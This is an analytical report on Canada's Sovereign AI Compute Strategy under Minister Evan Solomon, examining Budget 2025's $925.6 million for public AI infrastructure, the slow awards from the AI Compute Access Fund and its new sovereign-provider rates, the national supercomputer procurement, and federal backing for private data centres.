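# Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy and the Budget 2025 AI infrastructure funding under Evan Solomon

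## The $2 billion plan and what Budget 2025 added to it

The Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy is a federal plan to spend up to $2 billion on computing power for artificial intelligence. The government budgeted the money in April 2024 and launched the Strategy that December. Evan Solomon took over the plan in May 2025 as the country's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. Six months later, in Budget 2025, the government announced $925.6 million for public AI infrastructure, most of which it had already set aside. Dollar amounts are Canadian.

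Compute is the processing power that AI systems run on. Most of it comes from specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres with large power supplies and cooling systems. Developers need compute both to train a model on data and to run it each time somebody uses it. *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024), the Government of Canada release that launched the Strategy, defined compute as "the chips and the data centres".

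Smaller companies struggle to get compute because they bid against much larger buyers, as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that runs the Strategy's programmes, noted in its 2024 consultation paper. Weaker credit also puts them at a disadvantage, because a data-centre developer must show lenders large purchase commitments before it can borrow to build. *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Nichols, 2026) reported that demand is now so high that developers can choose their customers. An established foreign firm with a good credit rating is a safer choice than a start-up short of cash. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design the Strategy, called the start-ups' position a chicken-and-egg problem.

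ISED says universities and research institutes, by contrast, need predictable long-term funding and access to advanced digital infrastructure. The two needs are linked because a supercomputer requires money for electricity, staff and replacement chips for years after it opens.

The shortage has continued past the Strategy's first two years. Nichols cited a Boston Consulting Group estimate that Canada has about 300 megawatts of AI data-centre capacity, measured by the electricity the buildings can draw. *Budget 2026* (Department of Finance Canada, 2026), released on 5 November 2026, promised to help Canadian AI companies reach another 500 megawatts.

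### From Budget 2024 to the launch

Budget 2024 contained a $2.4 billion package for AI, of which $2 billion was for compute. ISED listed the rest as $200 million for regional development agencies to support start-ups and AI adoption, $100 million for a National Research Council programme for smaller businesses, $50 million for an AI safety institute, and $50 million for workers whom AI may affect.

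At that stage the government had two initiatives in mind for the $2 billion: a fund to help developers pay for computing in the near term, and a longer-term strategy to build capacity in Canada. It had not published how the money would be divided between them. ISED consulted on both from 26 June to 6 September 2024, through round tables and an online survey, and heard from more than 1,000 stakeholders in research, industry and civil society.

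The consultation paper offered several models. The government could build new facilities in partnership with industry. It could fund AI developers or pool their demand so that private builders would have customers in Canada. It could also support the builders themselves with grants, tax relief or help with energy costs. ISED said from the start that it would probably mix these approaches. For comparison, it cited what others were already spending, including £900 million in the United Kingdom and €7 billion through the European Union's joint supercomputing body.

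On 5 December 2024, François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, launched the Strategy, which combined elements of each model. Up to $700 million was for the AI Compute Challenge, which offers public money for new or larger commercial data centres to attract private investment. Up to $1 billion was for public supercomputing. Up to $300 million was for the AI Compute Access Fund, which pays part of smaller companies' computing bills. The Access Fund was meant to take effect first and help companies while the data centres were being built.

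*Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, a web page from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, divides the public $1 billion further. The largest part will fund a national supercomputer through the AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP). Shared Services Canada (the government's IT agency) and the National Research Council will lead a smaller secure facility for government and industry research, including work on national security. Up to $200 million will expand existing public machines in the near term, because participants in the consultation warned that new ones take time.

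The page gives no amounts for the supercomputer or the secure facility. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) lists $705 million for SCIP and $95 million for the secure facility, alongside the $200 million for near-term expansion. Officials wrote the note in June 2026 to prepare Solomon for questions in Parliament.

### What Solomon inherited

Solomon therefore took over a plan whose main choices were already made. The money had been divided three ways, the Compute Challenge had opened to proposals, and the government had promised to open the Access Fund in spring 2025. He also became responsible for the federal development agency for southern Ontario. He still held both roles on 25 November 2026, when Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada to make announcement on AI compute* (2026) gave notice of a further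 announcement by him.

Solomon did not get a department of his own. He appeared before the Senate with Mark Schaan, a deputy minister, on 14 April 2026, and said that his ministry "falls under" ISED, which also serves the Minister of Industry. The Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the session. Senator Denise Batters suggested that his political office, with about 17 staff, might outnumber the officials who answered directly to him. Solomon did not dispute the number, and replied that he had the full support of the department's public servants. Batters also objected that he had never received his own mandate letter. Prime Minister Mark Carney had sent all his ministers the same general letter of two and a half pages, so the public had no list of what Solomon was to achieve, on compute or anything else. Solomon said his goals would appear in the national AI strategy,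 which had not yet been published.

In practice the minister and his office set the direction. He led the renewal of the national AI strategy, was preparing new privacy legislation, and signs memoranda of understanding with companies. ISED runs the programmes, and its officials issue calls for proposals and assess the submissions with help from other departments. The Minister of Finance sets the size of the budget, with Parliament's approval. By November 2025 Champagne, who had launched the Strategy eleven months earlier, held that post.

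### The sums in Budget 2025

*Budget 2025* (Department of Finance Canada, 2025), which Champagne presented on 4 November 2025, proposed $925.6 million over five years, starting in 2025–26, for "large-scale sovereign public AI infrastructure" that public and private researchers could use. Of this, $800 million would come from funds "previously provisioned in the fiscal framework", the government's running forecast of its revenue and spending. Money provisioned there already counts towards the forecast deficit, even if no programme has received it yet.

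Of the $925.6 million headline figure, $800 million had already been set aside before Budget 2025. The remaining $125.6 million, about 14%, is new money. The budget also contained powers to back private data centres, but attached no specific sum to them.

A table at the end of the budget chapter gives the costs by year. Its AI line also includes TechStat, a small Statistics Canada programme to measure how organisations use AI, which the agency is to fund from existing resources. The last row below comes from subtracting the offsets.

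| Millions of dollars | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | 2027–28 | 2028–29 | 2029–30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI measures | 5 | 11 | 186 | 677 | 67 | 946 |
| Less: already provisioned | 4 | 5 | 181 | 610 | 0 | 800 |
| Less: existing departmental resources | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 21 |
| Net-new | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63 | 63 | about 125 |

The timing of the money seems to matter at least as much as the total. The budget changed very little for a laboratory that was short of chips in November 2025, because no net-new money arrives before 2028–29. Even counting the older funds, the government planned only $16 million for the first two years. More than 70% of the combined total falls in 2028–29, the last of the five years that Budget 2024 covered.

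The budget document does not identify the earlier decision that provided the $800 million, and commentators disagree about it. The Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, traced the money to the Fall Economic Statement of 2024, the government's mid-year fiscal update. The research organisation Signal49 traced it to the 2024 budget. ISED's figures support Signal49's account, because the $705 million for SCIP and the $95 million for the secure facility add up to exactly $800 million. No official document states the match, but the inference is fairly safe. If it is right, the two budgets together provide about $2.13 billion for compute, and adding $925.6 million to $2 billion counts the $800 million twice.

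The announcement still reflected a decision to keep the $800 million. A new government can cancel funding its predecessor set aside, and Budget 2025 also included a broad spending review with cuts across departments. But the decision confirmed an old promise, and the increase over that promise was small.

### Whether the sum includes the Sovereign Canadian Cloud

Budget 2025 also raised the prospect of a Sovereign Canadian Cloud, and readers have disagreed about whether the $925.6 million pays for it. Signal49's *The Future is Now* describes the whole amount as funding for a "Sovereign AI Cloud" that would serve fields with sensitive data, such as health care and public finance. Senator Pierre Moreau, the government's representative in the Senate, also conflated the funding with the cloud when he described the budget there on 6 November 2025.

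The budget's wording only weakly supports this reading. The passage on AI mentions the cloud once, in an introductory sentence about the compute infrastructure that the budget will help to build. The funding paragraph below it mentions only public AI infrastructure and compute capacity for research, and neither that paragraph nor the table lists a separate amount for the cloud. The government has since distinguished the two terms in a Senate of Canada exchange on 23 April 2026. It described sovereign compute as Canadian-controlled data centres that supply AI capacity to researchers and businesses, and sovereign cloud as the storage and management of sensitive information under Canadian law.

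Budget 2025 listed the cloud as an aim but did not give its cost. The money could come from the $925.6 million. But if the older $800 million of that is reserved for the supercomputer and the secure facility, at most $125.6 million would be left for a cloud, and none of it would be available before 2028–29.

### Announced, committed and spent

Much of the confusion about Canada's compute money comes from using the word "investment" for amounts at very different stages. The $2 billion and the $925.6 million are announced amounts, and the $2 billion is a maximum. Money is committed when the government signs an agreement with a recipient, as it did with the $240 million for the Toronto AI company Cohere, which members of Parliament questioned Solomon about in a committee hearing (transcript on openparliament.ca). It is spent only when the government pays it out, which may be years after the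 agreement is signed.

Press coverage of Budget 2025 confused the first of these stages with net-new money. Lewis's (2025) National Post story, *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'*, gave the full amount in its headline and put the $800 million in brackets further down. Mondaq's *Canada's AI Efforts in 2025* called the entire $925.6 million "additional". Ministers and officials have been imprecise about the later stages. Solomon told a House of Commons committee in February 2026 that a "$2-billion investment" backed the Strategy (House of Commons, 2026). The June briefing note describes the $2 billion plan as having already "made strategic investments", although the government was still choosing recipients for much of the money at the time.

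The Dais' *Reflections on Canada's 2025 Federal Budget* (2025), which came out two days after the budget, contained the bluntest figure: almost 90% of the direct funding for AI was not net-new. The arithmetic bears this out. With TechStat's $25 million added to both sides, $825 million of $950.6 million came from existing sources, or 87%. (The institute wrote "$800 billion" for the older compute money, an obvious slip for million.)

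The Dais meant this only partly as criticism. The government had closed a 30-day consultation on its new AI strategy only days before, and the institute was pleased that it had not announced new programmes before reading the answers. But it objected that Statistics Canada would have to run TechStat without new money while absorbing cuts elsewhere. The case for waiting also depended on the strategy coming soon, and the budget promised it by the end of 2025. Global News' *Ottawa's 'refreshed' AI strategy delayed to next year, minister says* (2025) reported that Solomon, without explaining the delay, told a parliamentary committee in December that the strategy would come in 2026. The government published it on 4 June 2026.

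For companies waiting for compute, whether the money was new arguably mattered less than whether it was delivered. On the morning of the budget, BetaKit (2025), a Canadian technology news site, reported that the sector wanted the "long-awaited delivery of previous budget promises". One senator asked twice how much of the 2024 money the government had used.

Senator Katherine Hay first asked on 12 June 2025, a month after Solomon took office, how much of the money had gone out and how the government would get the rest to companies and research institutes quickly. Marc Gold, then the government's representative, gave no figure, according to the Senate of Canada's *AI Compute Access Fund* (2025). He answered that the previous government had passed the measure and that the new one would allocate the funds responsibly, focusing on results over spending.

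Hay tried again on 6 November 2025, two days after the budget. According to the Senate of Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2025), she asked for an update on the 2024 funds the government had used and asked how the remaining balance would work with the new tranche. She described that tranche as "another $1 billion", so she too had treated the headline sum as new money. Moreau, Gold's successor, cited $4.2 billion a year in tax incentives for research, which is a separate programme. He then said the budget would enable Canada to build AI compute infrastructure, including sovereign clouds, and put this at $925 million. He had just begun a sentence about Solomon when the Speaker cut him off for time, and he promised to give Hay the information.

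Moreau had run out of time, so his answer is poor evidence that nothing had been spent. It does show that two days after the government announced $925.6 million, its spokesman in the Senate did not have a spending figure ready for the earlier $2 billion. The June 2026 briefing note gives more detail, including that the government had allocated the first $66 million of the Access Fund to 44 projects, but it gives no total for money paid out.

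## Helping smaller companies pay for computing: the AI Compute Access Fund

The AI Compute Access Fund reimburses smaller companies for part of what they pay for cloud computing, which is processing power rented in another firm's data centre. The fund has grown from $300 million to $1 billion since its launch in March 2025 (Government of Canada, 2025), and its rules now favour Canadian-owned providers. But by late November 2026, about 17 months after applications opened, the government had awarded only about 39% of the original $300 million.

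### Who can apply and which costs count

The June 2025 version of ISED's *Program Guide* contains the rules for the first call. An applicant must be a for-profit company registered in Canada that develops AI products or services, has fewer than 500 full-time employees, and has a research and development team in the country. It also needs either revenue or Series A financing, usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital. That excludes the youngest companies, whose credit is probably the weakest. Applicants submit a commercialisation plan and must have a contract with a computing provider before ISED will sign a funding agreement. BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026) lists much the same conditions for the call that opened in November 2026.

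The money can go towards training a model, adapting an existing one, or running one for customers. Eligible costs include computing, storage, software licences, monitoring and security. Taxes, legal fees, support plans and charges for transferring data do not count. Only payments under a service contract qualify, so a company cannot claim the cost of buying its own chips.

The range of $100,000 to $5 million applies to eligible costs over the whole project rather than the grant. In the first call, projects could last up to three years. A company with higher costs may still apply, but it can claim support for no more than $5 million of them. ISED advertised a maximum of $3.35 million in support, which is 67% of $5 million. The new top rate of 80% raises the maximum to $4 million.

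Some recipients will have to pay the money back. ISED gives non-repayable funding to projects with strong benefits to Canada and an acceptable level of risk. It can offer other applicants a repayable contribution, or one that it will forgive if the company meets milestones such as registering important intellectual property in Canada. The eventual cost to taxpayers may therefore be lower than the award totals suggest, but the government did not say how much of the first $66 million was repayable.

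Companies also have to pay their provider first and then claim back the fund's share, normally up to four times a year. ISED aims to review each claim within 30 business days, so a start-up could wait more than four months to be reimbursed. That wait is difficult for companies that already struggle to afford computing, which the programme is meant to help.

### How ISED chooses

Applicants first send a short statement of interest, and officials check within about five business days whether the company and its project are eligible. Those that pass may submit a full application during a call for applications. According to ISED's *Application Guide*, the full application includes two years of financial statements, a detailed budget, a commercialisation plan and a copy of the computing contract. Officials then assess the product's market, the company's management and finances, the technology's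 readiness, and the benefits to Canada.

ISED says on its programme page that it consults AI experts from the public and private sectors, and that it considers region, ownership, company size and risk because it wants a balanced portfolio. A good proposal can presumably lose to a slightly weaker one from a region with few recipients.

ISED also looks for financial statements that show an applicant is "self-sustainable", and it may run a credit check. These tests protect public money, but they favour companies that could have paid for more of the computing themselves. The published assessment factors do not include whether a project would go ahead without the subsidy, so it is hard to tell how much extra AI development the fund pays for.

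### The first awards and the delay

Start-ups had asked for this kind of help before the fund existed. The Logic quoted Bellemare of the start-up Reliant as saying that worrying "first and foremost about that bottom line" prevents innovation. Waabi, which develops AI for autonomous trucks, wanted Ottawa to start delivering money for computing costs.

Champagne launched the fund on 7 March 2025, but companies could not submit full applications until 25 June, after Solomon had taken over. The Government of Canada (2025) said then that officials would judge each company's capacity, how well the project fit the fund's aims, and how the project would benefit the country. The call closed on 31 July. ISED had said it would try to make decisions within 60 to 90 business days, or by about mid-December.

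Solomon announced the first awards on 12 May 2026, about five months after that. They provided $66 million for 44 projects, including $16.8 million for eight in British Columbia (Government of Canada, 2026). Recipients included SenseNet, which uses AI to detect wildfires, and Spare, which plans public transit routes. On 26 November, almost 16 months after the call had closed, Solomon added 45 companies and more than $52 million. This brought the fund's total to 89 companies and just over $118 million, an average of about $1.3 million each. If every recipient qualified for the 67% rate, the average project had roughly $2 million in eligible costs.

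The delay probably reduced what companies could claim. Under the first call's rules, claims normally cover only costs incurred after a company signs its agreement, and projects must end by 31 March 2028. A company that signed in mid-December 2025 would have had more than 27 months of eligible computing, while one that signed on the day of the November 2026 announcement would have 16. The later signer would have only four months if it used computing abroad, because ISED stops paying for foreign computing after March 2027. Officials can make exceptions for some earlier costs, and the government may still extend the older agreements.

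Under the guide, applicants also cannot revise a proposal once ISED has made an offer. Companies in the second group had written their plans by July 2025, and AI models and their computing needs have changed a great deal since then.

### The $700 million top-up

AI for All, the national AI strategy of June 2026, added $700 million to the fund. Hemmadi and McIntyre (2026), in *Canada's new AI strategy includes $500M fund to back key firms*, reported from an advance copy that this was new funding, so it is separate from the $700 million for the Compute Challenge. The government argued in the strategy that smaller firms had "no affordable domestic option" for computing and were therefore using foreign cloud platforms, which sent money abroad and put sensitive data outside Canadian jurisdiction.

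Companies waited almost six months for a call under the larger budget. The call opened on 26 November 2026 and is limited to health and life sciences, one of five priority sectors in the strategy. Faisal (2026), in *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute*, gives 17 December as the deadline for statements of interest and 31 March 2030 as the end of the programme. Full applications are due on 4 January 2027, as Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund* also reports. Applicants have just under six weeks, slightly longer than in the first call, though the period includes the Christmas holidays. Companies in agriculture, energy, manufacturing and transportation must wait for later calls.

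### What the new rates change

The first call paid up to 67% of the cost of computing in Canada and up to 50% of the cost of computing abroad. An American cloud company's data centre in Quebec qualified for the higher rate if the company had a registered Canadian entity and kept the data and equipment in Canada.

Ownership now decides it. The fund pays up to 80% if the provider is sovereign, which McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, explains as Canadian-owned and operated, with decision-making authority, data storage and processing all in the country. Canadian subsidiaries of foreign companies now attract up to 50%. For a bill of $1 million, at the maximum rates, the company's own share changes as follows:

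| Provider | Company's share, first call | Company's share, new call |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian-owned, computing in Canada | $330,000 | $200,000 |
| Foreign-owned, computing in Canada | $330,000 | $500,000 |
| Computing abroad | $500,000 (until March 2027) | Apparently the full $1 million |

The last entry is based on Faisal's description of the 50% rate as open to other "Canadian-based" providers. The middle row has received less attention than the headline 80% rate. A company that uses a foreign-owned data centre in Canada will pay about 1.5 times what it would have paid under the first call.

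The new rates give companies a strong incentive to choose a sovereign provider, which is cheaper for them as long as its price is less than 2.5 times the foreign-owned provider's. A company pays 20% of the sovereign provider's price or 50% of the foreign-owned provider's, so it would pay $500,000 if the sovereign provider charged $2.5 million or the foreign-owned provider charged $1 million.

Under the old rates, a similar calculation gives about 1.5, but only for a choice between computing in Canada and computing abroad. The first call created no preference between Canadian-owned and foreign-owned data centres in Canada, so the break-even price for that choice has risen from equal to 2.5 times as high.

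The incentive to choose a sovereign provider is weaker for large users because of the $5 million limit. A company buying $5 million of computing from a foreign-owned provider would pay $2.5 million itself. For the same computing from a sovereign provider, the fund would contribute at most $4 million, so the company would break even at a price of $6.5 million, only 1.3 times as high. Repayable funding also weakens the incentive, since the company eventually returns the subsidy.

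### What this means for taxpayers and local providers

Taxpayers pay most of any price difference. If a sovereign provider charges $1.5 million for work that a foreign-owned one would do for $1 million, the company saves $200,000 by choosing the sovereign provider, while the public contribution rises from $500,000 to $1.2 million. If the sovereign provider charges $2.5 million, the company pays the same either way, and the public contribution is $2 million, four times what it would be with the foreign-owned provider.

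A company that pays 20 cents of each extra dollar also has little reason to bargain, and its provider has some room to raise prices. The first call's rules allowed recipients to combine support from all levels of government up to 100% of eligible costs. If that rule still applies, a provincial grant could cover the remaining 20% and leave the company indifferent to price. Competition among sovereign providers and close ISED checks of project budgets would limit the problem.

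The higher rate also means the same budget supports less computing. The $700 million top-up would support $875 million of purchases at 80%, compared with $1.4 billion at 50%. In effect, the government is accepting less help for AI companies in exchange for more business for Canadian-owned providers.

That may be a reasonable trade if it helps a domestic industry grow. Stan (2026), in *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds*, says the aim is demand for local providers, and Solomon said the fund would help create the demand that supports investment in Canadian infrastructure. For small providers, $875 million over a little more than three years would be substantial income. But it would come from many companies with short contracts of a few million dollars each, whereas lenders to data-centre builders look for large purchase commitments. The fund can probably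 help existing providers fill and expand their facilities, but it seems less suited to financing a large new one.

Applicants often already have a provider, and the first call did not cover the data transfer fees they may face if they switch. If affordable domestic computing is as scarce as the government said in June, a larger subsidy may also raise prices more than capacity at first.

The fund took on this purpose later. One of its original objectives was to support "a diverse range of external compute suppliers" so that companies could stay competitive. BetaKit's *Feds announce $66 million for 44 businesses through AI Compute Access Fund* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Solomon described a "dual policy goal" of first giving companies access to computing and "secondarily" having them use Canadian providers. Six months later, the rates gave the secondary goal much more weight.

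### High demand, slow awards

Solomon called the fund "oversubscribed" in May, and BetaKit reported in November that demand had "vastly exceeded" the first $300 million, yet about $182 million of that sum had still not gone to any announced recipient. Companies may have requested far more than $300 million while officials had approved only $118 million. If so, a lack of money did not delay the first awards, and the extra $700 million would not by itself speed up the next ones.

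The size of the demand is hard to check because the May release refers only to "numerous applications", without giving their number or the total requested. Britain has disclosed more about a comparable scheme that gives start-ups time on public machines. Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million hours of chip time. Similar figures for Canada would show whether the fund turned away good projects or received many weak ones.

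The May release does not explain the delay either. It says officials assessed applications competitively and would make more offers as they finished their assessments. The process may account for some of the time, since it involves financial checks, outside experts and balancing regions and sectors. But ISED designed the process and set the target together, so this would not explain why it missed the target by so much. Applicants are unlikely to push for an explanation in public while ISED is still deciding on their funding, and it gives no detailed feedback to those it rejects.

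The government has so far announced the number of companies funded, the dollar amounts and what recipients intend to build, but not how much computing the companies have bought or which products have reached customers as a result. Some of this information should exist before long, because recipients must file annual reports on their spending and technical progress. If ISED counts the year from signing, the first reports from the May 2026 group would arrive around the middle of 2027, after the health and life sciences call has closed and possibly after ISED has chosen that call's recipients.

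## Building a public supercomputer and backing private data centres

The Access Fund helps companies rent computing in existing data centres. The government is trying to increase the supply as well. It will pay for a national supercomputer, which a university or non-profit will run for researchers and companies across the country. It also wants to help private firms finance large commercial data centres. The firms would own these centres and sell their capacity.

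### How the supercomputer programme works

SCIP, which will fund the supercomputer, began with a call for statements of interest in February 2025. Organisations had six weeks to respond, and for-profit companies could take part alongside universities and non-profits, according to the web page *Canadian sovereign AI*. The full call for applications, which ran from 15 April to 1 June 2026, was stricter, as only a non-profit or post-secondary institution incorporated in Canada could lead a bid, although companies could join as partners. ISED intends to choose a single recipient, which may represent a consortium, according to its *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program FAQ*.

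The winner can receive up to about $890 million over seven fiscal years, from 2026–27 to 2032–33, to design, build and operate the system. That is $185 million more than the June 2026 briefing note listed for SCIP. The new money in Budget 2025 probably accounts for most of the difference, and the rest may be for years after 2029–30, the last year in that budget's table. ISED's program guide makes any funding agreement conditional on Parliament approving the money.

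ISED has split the work into an Infrastructure Build Layer and a National Service Layer, according to its *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* web page. The $890 million is for the Build Layer, which covers the hardware, data centre and systems administration. The Service Layer covers user accounts, training, research advice, data services and resource allocation. ISED will choose the Service Layer's provider separately, so the organisation that builds the machine will not be the one that allocates time on it. Both layers need to be ready before researchers across the country can make good use of the system.

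Companies will get part of the capacity for research and development. ISED has not set their share and asked each bidder to propose one. The operator may charge companies for private work, and bidders had to explain how they might reinvest that income in running and expanding the machine.

ISED bases 60% of a bid's score on technical execution and 40% on the programme's priorities, which include speed, sovereignty and economic impact. But 13 of the 21 technical categories, including the bidder's experience, chip supply and building readiness, also count towards the priorities score. A university with power connected and a supplier under contract therefore has a large advantage over one with an empty site and a better long-term plan. That seems reasonable for a project that is already late, though it favours the few institutions that run large machines today.

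Chip prices are a risk for every bidder. In its *Overview of the AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP) and Application Process* (2026), ISED warned applicants that the price of advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, had recently risen significantly and could remain volatile. It therefore did not specify how many GPUs the system must have. Because the funding is capped, higher prices would mean a smaller machine unless the winner finds money elsewhere. If GPU prices rose by 25%, for example, the same chip budget would buy 20% fewer GPUs. ISED encouraged bidders to seek provincial, municipal and private contributions, but did not require a set amount.

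### Who is bidding, and when the machine could open

ISED does not release applicants' names, so the full list of bidders is unknown. Queen's University and Simon Fraser University announced in March 2026 that they would bid together. According to The Queen's Journal's *Queen's, Simon Fraser University partner on bid for national supercomputing system*, Queen's would host a machine that ranks among the world's ten most powerful. Simon Fraser would run a smaller one, in the top 25, where users could start projects before moving them to the larger system. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, a federally funded non-profit that pools universities' computing power, had also expressed interest, according to Hemmadi's *Canada needs a builder for one of the world's most powerful supercomputers* (2026).

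ISED told applicants in May that it expected to notify the winner in autumn 2026, but it missed that date too. On 30 October, Solomon said the decision would come "early in the new year" (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). The government had not named a winner by early December.

The first service could plausibly begin in mid-2028 at the earliest. ISED wants the hardware in place and "significant service" available 18 months after it signs a funding agreement. If it chose a winner and signed in January 2027, the target date would be July 2028. If negotiations took six months after that choice, the date would move to early 2029. The federal spending plan fits this timing, since most of the money is planned for the fiscal year that starts in April 2028.

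This target is for partial service only. ISED allows the winner to install the machine in phases, so full capacity could come later. The funding ends in March 2033, so a machine that opened in July 2028 would have less than five years of federal support. Bidders had to show how they would pay for the machine after that, when many of the original chips may also need replacing.

The system could still be a large improvement for Canadian researchers. In November 2025 none of the world's 50 most powerful supercomputers was in Canada, according to the Top500 ranking that Hemmadi cites. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, which ranked 11th when it opened in July 2025. Europe's contract for LUMI-AI, a supercomputer in Finland, is worth €387.8 million, or roughly $600 million. SCIP's maximum of $890 million is higher, but it also has to pay for staff and several years of operation, and may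 include a building. The amount left for hardware could be much closer to the European figure.

### What researchers can use before 2028

Until the new machine opens, Canadian researchers will depend mostly on existing public systems, which the Strategy's $200 million for near-term upgrades is meant to expand. The most powerful of these in the November 2025 ranking was probably Fir at Simon Fraser, which opened that September with $80 million in public funding and placed 78th. *Inside the GTA facility housing one of Canada’s most powerful supercomputers* (Scott, 2026) describes another, Trillium, in the Toronto area. Researchers use it for work such as simulating oceans and modelling stars, so AI projects must share the country's public machines with many other kinds of science. ISED also awarded the Digital Research Alliance $341 million in April 2025, but under a separate research infrastructure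 programme.

On 30 October 2026 the government announced that Canada had joined the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, the European Union's shared supercomputing programme. McLauchlan reports that its network includes 14 supercomputers and 10 quantum computers. Canadian researchers and businesses will be able to apply for time on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. Solomon said Canada was open to adding its own supercomputer to the network once it is built.

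This may be the quickest way for some Canadian research groups to use a very large machine, because JUPITER already exists. But they will have to apply for time, and membership does not guarantee that any group will get it. Nancy Ross, the vice-principal for research at Queen's, told The Queen's Journal that researchers now buy time on foreign clouds, which is expensive and "not secure". European machines could reduce the cost, but a hospital that cannot send patient data abroad would still need computing in Canada.

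### Budget 2025's tools for private data centres

In December 2024, before Solomon took office, the government tried to encourage private construction by promising $15 billion in loans and equity for data centres that Canadian pension funds also backed. It hoped to create $45 billion in projects, but it never launched the programme, and Budget 2025 did not revive it. Hemmadi (2025), in *Budget reveals how Ottawa plans to make data-centre deals*, reported that the budget gave Solomon powers to make deals but no new capital for them.

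The first tool was a mandate to negotiate with companies that build and finance data centres. Solomon can look for promising projects and sign memoranda of understanding with their developers. The second was permission in the budget for the Canada Infrastructure Bank, a $45 billion federal lender, to invest in data centres. The government also planned to support construction by becoming an anchor customer for the computing it needed. If a department signed a long contract for part of a new data centre, the developer could show lenders a reliable source of income.

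A senior official told Hemmadi that the government would work out the form of help project by project. It might promise to buy a certain amount of computing for its own use, or guarantee a developer's revenue, paying only if income falls below an agreed level. For instance, a developer that expected $100 million a year but earned $70 million could receive the missing $30 million.

The day before the budget, Solomon said developers had made "lots of requests for the government to backstop" their projects, but that the government was not there to support a huge industry. He also warned that demand for AI might not rise smoothly. That risk is a good reason to avoid broad guarantees, because data centres cost billions of dollars and their chips need regular replacement.

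Federal demand may also take years to move to new Canadian data centres. Departments already rent computing from Google, Microsoft and Oracle. ISED estimated that it would need up to three years to move its computing away from Amazon Web Services, and that the only likely alternatives were other very large cloud companies. A new Canadian data centre could not count on much federal business in its first years unless departments started planning the switch well before it opened.

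### What followed the budget

In January 2026 the government invited proposals for data centres with more than 100 megawatts of planned capacity. Developers had one month to submit an intake form. ISED's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* lists the criteria, which include Canadian control, energy use, readiness, cost and Indigenous participation. A proposal could lead to a non-binding memorandum of understanding, and ISED could also pass it to the Infrastructure Bank or other federal agencies. The law firm Torys noted in *Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres* (2026) that the government had given few details about how a memorandum would lead to support.

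On 11 May 2026, the government announced its first choice, saying it was advancing work with the telecommunications company Telus on a large data centre project in British Columbia. Telus said customers had bought all the capacity of its first "AI factory", in Rimouski, Quebec. But the Government of Canada (2026) said in the same release that it had not yet committed or distributed any funding.

In September 2026, ten months after the budget, Telus was still the only company the government had backed through the programme's call for proposals, and the two had not announced a final deal (Hemmadi, *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits*, 2026). The government had not publicly committed any money. Meanwhile, private companies were planning very large facilities of their own, such as the $13 billion complex Meta had commissioned near Edmonton.

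These projects show that some data centres in Canada can raise enough private capital. Large companies can finance data centres for their own use or sign contracts that lenders trust. Federal support is more useful where it changes who can get computing power, which the government aims to do with its latest promise.

### The 500-megawatt pledge

In Budget 2026, the government promised in November to "enable Canadian AI companies to access 500 [megawatts] of sovereign AI compute". It plans to attract private capital with financial tools such as backstops and offtake agreements. The budget's wording describes access for companies, although headlines about a federal 500-megawatt pledge could suggest that the government will own this capacity. NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre of Canada’s technology* (2026) summarised it more accurately as "financial backing".

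The pledge is a response to the start-ups' weak credit. According to Scott's BetaKit article, the government appears likely to group small companies together and guarantee their commitments to buy computing. The government has used similar tools for carbon capture and mining projects, but had apparently not settled the details for data centres.

If 20 start-ups together promise to rent 100 megawatts for five years, a lender may doubt that all of them will survive that long. With a backstop, the government would agree to pay for capacity that failed companies could no longer buy, perhaps until the data centre's owner found new customers. With an offtake agreement, the government would contract in advance to buy the capacity and could then pass it on to the start-ups. Either way, the lender could rely on the government's credit, and the developer would have less reason to prefer a large foreign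 customer.

A backstop costs little if the start-ups do well, which makes it attractive to a government short of money. But if demand for AI fell sharply, many start-ups would close at the same time, data centre owners would struggle to replace them, and the government would face several claims at once. It could limit its losses by capping each guarantee and asking developers to bear the first part of any shortfall.

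Guarantees also cannot supply computing quickly. "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price," Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab told BetaKit. Cheaper borrowing can help a developer start building, but companies still have to wait for construction, chips and an electricity connection.

The 500-megawatt target would more than double Canada's AI capacity, from the 300 megawatts that Boston Consulting Group counts today to 800. Bell, the telecommunications company, plans a single data centre in Saskatchewan with 1,200 megawatts, four times the current national total. Mullin, who helped design the Strategy, called 500 megawatts reasonable but said it "may be only a small share of demand by 2028, 2029".

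The government could spread the 500 megawatts across several projects. If it reserved part of a data centre such as Bell's for start-ups, it could count that capacity towards the pledge even if Bell would have built the whole facility anyway. This would still help the start-ups, which might otherwise lose the space to larger customers, but the pledge would then add less than 500 megawatts to Canada's total capacity.

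### Electricity, water and local consent

Data centres also increase demand for local power and water. More than two-thirds of Canadians oppose having one near their homes, according to an Angus Reid Institute poll cited in BetaKit's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and others sign Canada’s new data centre framework*. Mississauga, Ontario, and Rocky View County, Alberta, are among the municipalities that have paused new projects.

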